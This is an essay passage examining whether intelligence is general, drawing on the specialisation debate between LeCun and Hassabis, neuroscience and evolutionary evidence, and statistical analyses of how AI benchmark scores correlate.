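In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) argue that AI research should drop generality as a goal. They hold that a useful definition of AI's goal must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They consider definitions based on what people can do inconsistent, because people aren't general. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can be strong in all computable environments. OpenAI's, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, can't be assessed without an ever-growing list of tests.

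The proposed replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect a single architecture to achieve this. They favour systems that learn from unlabeled data, build a model of the world to plan with, and combine specialised parts. They reply to Hassabis, and to Elon Musk, who had backed him, that even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, its finite memory, time and attention let it solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

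Some of this is persuasive. How fast a system learns something new is a better guide to its future usefulness than a list of what it can already do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models, would seven years ago probably have called today's models AGI, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

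The theorem is no reason to prefer adaptability, though. Averaged over all possible tasks, no system adapts faster than any other, so superhuman adaptable intelligence is just as impossible as general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks that have "utility", which they leave others to define. Defenders of AGI can make the same restriction, and most do. Measuring how fast a system learns new tasks also requires choosing the tasks.

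Their objection to Legg and Hutter is also too hasty. Universal intelligence is a scale on which imperfect agents can also be scored. The weights of all environments have a finite sum, so a finite number of fairly simple environments must account for nearly all of it. An agent can therefore score well without performing well in every environment. The more serious problem is that the score can't be calculated, because K(μ) isn't computable.

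Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't depend on averaging over all tasks. If a system spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks, it has none left for any of them, so a specialist will outperform it. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold. They also note that many large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which they regard as a form of specialisation.

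However, nobody proposes to learn infinitely many tasks, and for a finite number the argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If two tasks share half of what there is to learn, a system that learns both needs to learn the shared half only once. Whether tasks involving proteins and laundry share anything useful depends on the tasks themselves, and the no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on it.

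### What is verbal and what is not

LeCun says his objection is to the word "general". In his conversation with Manyika, he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise. Both could replace "general" with "able to learn most of what people can learn" without changing what they believe about chess, Turing machines or the theorem.

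Hassabis and LeCun do disagree about how much of the world a learner can hope to understand. Hassabis suggests in an interview (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that most things in nature have a stable structure because they evolved and survived over time. If so, most problems in nature are learnable, and a single bias might suit many of them. LeCun compares us to a physicist with a container of gas. The physicist knows its pressure and temperature, which is almost nothing compared with the positions and speeds of all the molecules, and calls the rest heat. There may be structure in the rest that we aren't built to perceive. Goldblum and colleagues compressed their datasets easily, which fits both views, since people collected the data.

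The other disagreement is about design. LeCun expects that predicting text token by token will not lead to human-level AI, and that capable systems will consist of different specialised parts. Hassabis is more optimistic about foundation models. One could test part of this by giving a single system and a set of specialists the same data and computing budget, then comparing their results on each task. The outcome would depend on how much the tasks have in common.

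## What does the evolution of brains show?

Demis Hassabis marvelled that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747. His remark is a short version of an argument from evolution. Natural selection did not reward our ancestors for proving theorems or designing wings, yet it produced brains that can do both, so a general learner can arise from a process that never trained it on those tasks. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly cited the brain when discussing whether neural networks could one day do everything people do. In a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre for research on intelligence, he said, "We have a proof of existence. The brain is a neural network."

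An existence proof needs only one example, and human mathematical ability is hard to dispute. But evolution only partly explains that ability, since mathematicians also train on mathematics, usually for ten or twenty years. The example also doesn't show which feature of human beings is responsible. If human breadth comes mostly from one learning mechanism, a single AI architecture might achieve similar breadth. If it comes from many inherited circuits, or from methods that people have collected over thousands of years, the brain is a weaker precedent.

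### Is the cortex the same all over?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and different parts of it deal with sight, hearing, movement, language and planning. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these parts consist of columns, small vertical groups of cells that process whatever input they receive by the same method. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) quotes his view that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". In his view, an area controls movement because of what it connects to.

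Mountcastle relied partly on a 1974 count that found about 110 neurons in a small cylinder of tissue, wherever in the cortex it came from. A 2008 paper by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues contradicted this uniformity. According to Citizendium, it found that the number of neurons under each unit of cortical surface varies roughly threefold among primates. Carlo and Stevens counted again in 2013, and their results supported uniformity. Haueis reports that most neuroscientists now reject cortical columns as a universal building block, partly because some species perform the same functions without them.

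A weaker idea has survived, which is that the layers of the cortex share a basic wiring pattern, called the "canonical microcircuit", whether or not they form columns. How well this pattern holds across species is still an open question, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026). *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) covers only the sensory areas, because there is meaningful evidence that the frontal cortex performs different computations.

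Experiments on ferrets tested the idea more directly. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing, in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles as selectively as cells in the visual cortex do. The map they formed was less orderly. In the visual cortex, preferred angles are arranged like spokes around points called pinwheels. Three normal animals had 4.5 pinwheels per square millimetre of visual cortex, while four rewired animals had 1.1 per square millimetre of auditory cortex.

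Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with the rewired auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light shown to the normal side. Next, they showed the light only to the rewired side. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, a ferret that experienced this light as a noise should have gone the way it had learned for sounds. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that they still did so after the researchers had destroyed the normal visual route on that side, but mostly failed once the rewired auditory cortex was gone too. The ferrets could also tell patterns of stripes apart, though their eyesight was less sharp than through the normal pathway.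 In MIT News' *part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'*, Sur concluded that experience has enormous effects but does not write on a blank slate.

Makin and Krakauer deny that the cortex can take on just any job. The visual and auditory areas have much the same basic architecture, so one generic operation may serve for both, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had grown into the prefrontal cortex. They also point out that many babies who have strokes around birth, when the brain ought to be most flexible, never recover fully. When language does recover after damage to the left side, it usually moves to the matching areas on the right, which also play some part in language in healthy people.

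This is a good argument against the idea that cortex can become anything, but it is consistent with much of Mountcastle's theory, which predicts that a single operation works on both light and sound. It remains doubtful whether the same operation also accounts for planning and reasoning, which matter most for the comparison with AI.

### More of the same cells

Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, disputes several things that neuroscientists had long taken for granted, such as that people have 100 billion neurons and an overdeveloped cortex. The average is about 86 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) shows that the human brain has the weight one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of them in the cortex. Our closest relatives simply have fewer, an estimated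 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*

Elephants have more neurons than humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

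These numbers suggest that evolution got from ape to human mainly by scaling up the same kind of brain, much as AI companies have built ever larger networks. The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Counts also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies in which the highest human count was about twice the lowest or more. In one of them the lowest was 7.2 billion, not far above common estimates for chimpanzees. Counting methods differ, so any single comparison is uncertain, but a person at the bottom of that range still learns to talk, unlike a chimpanzee.

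### How much can a genome specify?

*A Decade Later* (2025) describes a June 2015 essay in which Jacob Cannell, who now heads the computing company Vast, argued that the brain is a "universal learning machine". He held that people inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough brain layout, and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn everything else. One of his reasons was that the genome has little room for more.

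A rough calculation supports his claim. Specifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list for 10^14 synapses, the figure LeCun used, would need 3.6 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in it.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador started from the same mismatch and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that because the genome can't list all the brain's connections, it must instead contain compact rules for growing useful circuits, and that these rules produce much of the ability we credit to learning. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a colt can walk within hours of birth, with little time to practice. On this view, training an AI model corresponds mostly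 to evolution, and an animal's learning during its lifetime is closer to a final adjustment.

The calculation only rules out a genome that specifies every connection, so it can't settle the matter. The genome's six billion bits are six times the size of the program Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game, although they also have to encode the rest of the body.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further than Zador and compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with many tools that each evolved for one problem of hunter-gatherer life. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the visible sides read "beer", "cola", "25 years old" and "16 years old". When asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, most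 people correctly choose "beer" and "16 years old". When the rule has the same logical form but links letters to numbers, fewer than a quarter get it right. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that we have inherited a special ability to detect cheats. But a general learner could produce the same result, because people have far more practice with rules about who may do what than with rules about letters and numbers.

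Critics of Cannell's essay pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, as one would expect if genes assigned the jobs. Cannell answered that an area might become visual merely because visual input arrives there. Evidence from reading supports him on this point. Literate people develop a region that responds to written words, in much the same place whatever script they read, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a region specifically for reading.

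The most plausible position combines the two. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes an account of the brain by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. In this account, a large subsystem learns from experience, while a mostly hardwired one supplies the goals and rewards. If this is right, the learning subsystem may be very general, but what a person learns depends heavily on the hardwired one.

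### Generalists, specialists and Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues think that biology favours specialists. They cite ecologists who hold that a generalist carries traits for many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The idea is sensible, but ecologists who have looked for this disadvantage, for instance in insects that feed on several plants, have often failed to find it. Koalas, which eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, and rats, which eat almost anything, have both survived. A specialist tends to do well as long as its surroundings stay the same.

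Learning is also an unusual way to be a generalist, because the animal doesn't need a separate inherited trait for each environment. But it requires a long childhood and a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. An AI company can buy far more power than any animal could get from food, so energy limits generality less in machines than in animals. At the CBMM panel, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence, one that needs too much energy to have evolved.

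Goldfeder and colleagues' other piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts at an adult level than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and we are not very good at it. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks feel easy to us when they were necessary for survival.

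The paradox shows that human effort is a poor measure of how hard a task is, but it is now less clear evidence about specialisation. Conversation comes naturally to people, yet neural networks learned to converse before any robot could do a plumber's work. Sutskever explained the lag in robotics more simply, saying that robots were expensive and nobody had collected much data from them, while the internet was full of text. He and Hassabis expected robots to improve quickly once the data existed. AI's uneven abilities may therefore reflect the availability of written data as much as the skills that evolution optimised.

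### How much of human ability is culture?

The oldest fossils that many anthropologists assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago, so our species had neither for some 96% of its history. The brain may have kept changing for part of that time, since skulls reached their present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, but that was still long before farming began. The physics of the seventeenth century therefore probably did not depend on a new kind of brain.

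The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans' main advantage is the ability to learn from one another, which lets us accumulate methods no individual could have invented. His examples include explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861, the stranded members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. The explorers left out steps in its preparation, which probably let an enzyme in the plant destroy their vitamin B1, and they wasted away even though they ate their fill.

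Henrich makes the point with a small model. Imagine a population of geniuses, each of whom has a 10% chance of working out some invention alone but only one friend to learn from. Another population consists of sociable people who have a 0.1% chance of inventing it but ten friends. Anyone who doesn't invent it has a 50% chance of picking it up from each friend who has it. If p is the chance of inventing it alone and n the number of friends, the share x of people who have the invention settles where

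x = p + (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − x/2)^n)

This gives 18% for the geniuses and 99.9% for the sociable people. Henrich chose the numbers, so the model shows only that connections can matter more than brilliance. Experimental evidence comes from a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, each succeeding about two thirds of the time. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third.

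The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that we inherit through culture some of the mechanisms of thought as well as its contents. She believes that imitation, understanding other people's minds and even language develop much as reading does, out of general learning processes that are only somewhat stronger in us than in other apes. Many developmental psychologists reject this account for language, which children acquire early and with little instruction.

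Culture can't be the full explanation either, because it depends on a brain that can absorb it. In the late 1940s the American psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes taught signs, which suit them better than speech, learned a hundred or more, but none went on to learn school arithmetic.

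The cultural account weakens the inference from a universal architecture to broad AI capability, because a human brain without accumulated cultural knowledge does not build a 747. But a language model gets that knowledge from its training data. Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be available for the Industrial Revolution. If Henrich is right, a system that can absorb what people have written might become broadly capable the way most people do, without being an especially good inventor.

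### General intelligence in other animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for a similar factor in other species and found it in several, especially rodents and primates. In a study of 56 mice by Louis Matzel and colleagues, one factor accounted for 38% of the variation across five learning tasks. Burkart and colleagues also tried to explain why selection would favour general ability, given that learning by trial and error is slow and risky. They argue that young animals learn much of what they need from others, which is faster and safer, and that selection for social learning improves other kinds of learning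 as a by-product.

Critics replied that the tests might share something other than intelligence, since a healthy, bold or hungry animal will do better at almost any task that ends in food. The percentages can also mislead. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. With five unrelated tests this is already 20%, and 38% requires a correlation of only about 0.22. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185. That means that an animal's score on one task typically predicts about 3% of the variation in its score on another.

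There seems, then, to be a weak general factor in some animals. Even a strong one would not show that a single mechanism underlies performance across tasks, because a general factor describes differences between individuals. If all mice had the same all-purpose learning mechanism, it would contribute nothing to the differences in their scores.

### One species, looking at itself

The argument from evolution rests on one example of a species that does science, our own. Anyone who asks how often evolution produces such a species must belong to one, whether it happens in half of the lineages where brains grow large or in one in a million. Our existence therefore shows that the chance isn't zero and very little else. Whales, elephants, other apes and parrots are better evidence. None of them does mathematics, although one species had to be first and the others may just not have got there yet.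 This doesn't make general AI unlikely, because developers, unlike evolution, aim for it and can try again every few months.

Universality doesn't help to explain why humans are the exception. A rat that learned to press a lever except when two lights are both on would be computing NAND, a logical operation from which engineers can build any digital circuit. If an experimenter wrote down each answer and set the next pair of lights, the rat could carry out any computation. A person with pencil and paper is universal in the same sense, but does more of the work alone. If rats and people are both universal in principle, the difference between them must lie in what they learn, how fast they learn it, and from whom.

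People disagree about how large that difference is. Hinton recalled at the panel that he had once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether someone who understood everything about a rat would be more or less than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Pinker said much less. Hinton thought most biologists would say such a person was most of the way there.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

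David Deutsch would agree with Pinker and go further. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that anything could create. In his view, the step from animals to people was a jump, like the one from a calculator to a programmable computer, and no further jump is possible. A more advanced being could think faster and remember more, but we can make up for that with machines, and we could in principle understand any idea it had. LeCun's count of functions would not change Deutsch's view, because explaining something doesn't require storing a table of answers.

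Deutsch argues from computational universality that we can carry out any computation another mind can, so only a lack of speed or memory could stop us from grasping an explanation. But people can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would make excellent moves and might have no idea why they were good. Being able to follow an explanation also doesn't guarantee being able to discover it, and discovery is what Deutsch means by creativity. He may be right that creativity is universal too, but Turing's theorem doesn't show it.

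Deutsch thinks universal explainers spent nearly 300,000 years without science because early societies used creativity mainly to copy their traditions accurately, and punished people who tried to improve them. So he too needs culture to explain the timing. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he thinks it plausible that a single idea separates us from a machine that can explain things, since the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees are small. But he thinks nobody will build such a machine by training programs to behave well on tasks.

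His idea of a single jump is hard to test. A mind that could explain most of physics but never the rest, however long it tried, would count against the idea. But in practice, such a mind would be very difficult to distinguish from one that was only slow or had not yet thought of the right question.

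## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

An AI model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Correlations of around 0.7 between tests are typical, far higher than those Poirier and colleagues found in animals. In this sense capabilities have converged, but the cause is harder to determine. A single ability may lie behind all the scores, in which case improving it would raise them all. But the scores would look much the same if developers were working on every skill at once, and then each skill would need separate work to improve.

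### Five models and three tests

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To find the correlation between maths and coding, subtract 30, the average on both tests, from every score, and multiply each model's two differences. This gives 200, 0, 0, 100 and 400, which add up to 700. If the two columns were identical, the total would be 1,000, so the correlation is 700/1,000 = 0.7. The other two pairs of tests have the same correlation. A correlation matrix lists the figures for all pairs:

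| | Maths | Coding | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pictures | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. The three tests are interchangeable here, so their weights are equal and the component amounts to a model's average score. It accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80% of the variation, by the same formula as for the mice. The other 20% comes from A, B and C, which have the same average but different strengths.

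Researchers often call a dominant component a general factor too, but strictly speaking, factor analysis describes only the variation that the tests share. It excludes variation specific to each test, including chance errors. A factor's share of the common variation is therefore not comparable with a component's share of the total variation.

The 80% is easy to misread because the positive correlations come entirely from D and E, which are better at everything. Among A, B and C alone, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5. If A, B and C came out in 2023, D in 2025 and E in 2026, average scores rise by ten points a year, and subtracting this trend leaves only the negative correlations.

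Correlations also don't depend on the average level of the scores. If every model scored ten points lower on picture tasks, the correlations would stay the same. So a set of models can show a strong general factor and still share a serious weakness.

### One large dimension

The research group Epoch AI used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, to compare benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation rank two models in the same order about 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 (about 80% of the time) for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 (about 75%) for benchmarks in different categories. So a coding test predicts the order of models on a maths test nearly as well as on another coding test. The individual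 correlations are rough, because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI also publishes an index that gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which places models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The S-shaped function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and if α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. The method gives each model only one C, so it assumes that capability has a single dimension and can't prove it. But the assumption fits the data fairly well. Across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the formula accounted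 for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on a public leaderboard from July 2026 that covered 421 model configurations (the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts twice) and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in these scores. With random scores for the same number of models and tests, it would exceed 15% only about one time in 20. The second component was smaller than chance alone could produce.

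Several other groups have done similar calculations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten common benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) used creative tasks such as storytelling. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three dimensions larger than expected by chance, one of them far larger than the others. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that in people, the largest component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation across mental tests.

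| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |

The creativity factor in AGC-Bench may not be a separate ability. It remained after adjustment for the models' scores on one analogy test, but a single test is a poor measure of general capability, so much of the factor may still reflect that capability.

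Predictions provide more practical evidence because they can be wrong. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the possible scores missing. Two dimensions accounted for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, their method predicted its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a stricter test, which used only data from before each model's release, the median error on 27 new models was 4.83 points. A new model's scores on five benchmarks therefore give a good idea of its scores on most of the others that developers publish.

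### Smaller dimensions

Some of the remaining variation is systematic. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for only about half the variation, and a second was on the border of statistical significance. Models high on the second component were good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but weaker at vision and very hard maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted. Companies evidently have different priorities, though these affect scores much less than overall capability does.

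To test whether the smaller dimensions help with prediction, Zhu predicted each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other 11. A model's average score accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was too consistent to be chance, and three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average. However, three factors did better only with methods that add up weighted scores. Decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall, did better with the single average.

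New kinds of test may reveal further dimensions of ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle that involves completing a pattern of shapes, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, the true correlation could easily lie anywhere between −0.57 and 0.68.

Krakauer argues that the general dimension has been weakening. He applied the same method to three successive periods, using one benchmark for general knowledge, two for maths and one for programming:

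| Release dates | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that companies first built ever larger versions of much the same model, then began to specialise, for instance in models that write out long chains of reasoning. But the last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to remove any real connection between the tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, a figure that high would arise by chance more often, so the last figure is no evidence of a decline.

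The fall from 92% to 80% may also be partly due to the first period being twice as long. Models released over a longer time differ more in overall capability, which raises the correlations. When Krakauer pooled all the models, the first component stayed above 90%. Zhu's figure of 79.4% comes from different tests and later models, so it doesn't show whether there was a decline, but the general dimension has clearly not disappeared.

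Krakauer also thinks that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average. The component was close to a plain average of the five scores. Once we subtract a model's average from its scores, the differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation must then be −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. For example, competition maths and hard science questions remained positively correlated, perhaps because both reward long reasoning.

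### People on the same scales

A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't represent this difference, because whichever of the two had the higher score would be expected to do better on both tests.

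An extension of Epoch AI's index from September 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The best models stood in a different place on each scale:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | Visual puzzles | Above average people, below experts |
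| Scientific knowledge | Advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics | Above every human group |
| Long practical tasks | Programming and freelance projects | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-answering | Quizzes on common sense and school science | Below people, but the newest models had not taken the main tests |

The exact positions are uncertain, and the models have continued to improve since. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each test-taker. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long practical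 tasks. The second assumption also pushes the estimates of all four abilities upwards with every release, so the results are poor evidence about whether the abilities rise together.

The contrast between people and models is visible in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on these assumptions. On one set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, skilled non-specialists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scored about 95%. The general factor among AI models describes how the models differ from one another, and there was no reason to expect people to differ from models in the same way.

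### Why the scores are correlated

Scale is the most obvious reason that abilities rise together, because larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models with published sizes on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, the correlation fell to 0.48.

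Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size. His figures support a weaker conclusion, since three quarters of the average correlation remained after accounting for size, and size explained only about 47% of the variation in the factor. But the number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out how much data a model was trained on. Even if size explained the whole factor, abilities would still rise together, and size would be the reason.

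Companies don't publish the sizes of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The dates accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis with three factors. The first factor's share of the common variation fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval is wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. A similar adjustment by Krakauer reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Real models therefore differ from the five in the invented example, whose positive correlations disappeared once we removed the trend.

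A model's release date is a proxy for computing power, data quality and training methods, which tend to improve together. Removing the trend over time shows how models differ from others of the same age, which matters to someone choosing between them, but it also removes much of the progress we want to explain.

Training data could also produce the correlations. Language models learn from collections of internet text that contain maths, code and stories. A model trained on a larger or cleaner collection may therefore be better at all three, even if learning one does nothing for the others.

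Developers also try to do well on the same tests. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 reported the best results on 19 varied benchmarks, and any company that wants to match those results has to work on all of them. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

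Preparation for tests can also hide a common ability. If one company trains its model for the first of two similar maths tests and another trains for the second, the two tests will rank the models differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model the same preparation for each test, and the rankings on two related maths benchmarks then agreed more closely, so unequal preparation had evidently reduced the agreement. This result is little evidence about tests as different as maths and storytelling, where a common effort to do well on everything could still raise the correlation between scores.

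The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small skills, such as reading a table or keeping track of a condition, and that a model's strength in one is unrelated to its strength in the others. Each test draws equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so their correlation will be about 49/70 = 0.7. Three such tests would give the same correlation matrix as the five invented models, with a first component that explains 80% of the variance, even though that component comes only from the overlap in skills.

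Thomson's theory seems especially plausible for language models, because nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand written instructions and answer in the right form. It also predicts that a test drawing on quite different skills would correlate weakly with the rest. Another theory of human intelligence holds that abilities are separate at first but help one another develop. These explanations can all be partly true, and more correlations of the same kind won't distinguish them. To do that, researchers need to train a model on one task and measure how its performance on others changes.

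### Could the architecture be the cause?

Practically all the language models in these studies are transformers, as Kearns points out. A design that the models share can't explain the differences between them, just as a shared learning mechanism couldn't explain the differences between mice. The transformer architecture therefore can't account for the general factor, although Krakauer suggests that a factor reflecting that architecture would be closer to a real mechanism than one reflecting shared data.

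The architecture may still explain why more training raises many scores instead of only a few. To find out, researchers need to train other designs in the same way. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared a transformer with two versions of Mamba, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Each model had about 8 billion weights and was trained on the same data. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but they were worse at copying information from their input, such as one person's number from a long phone book. A Mamba hybrid with a few of the transformer's attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks.

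This suggests that broad ability doesn't depend on the transformer, and that much of a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses comes from its data and training, while the design affects certain skills. But a handful of models is far too few to calculate a general factor for each design. A better test would train many models of each design, at several sizes and on the same data, and compare the correlation matrices between designs. If the matrices were alike, the general factor would depend little on the design.

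## Does skill at some tasks carry over to others?

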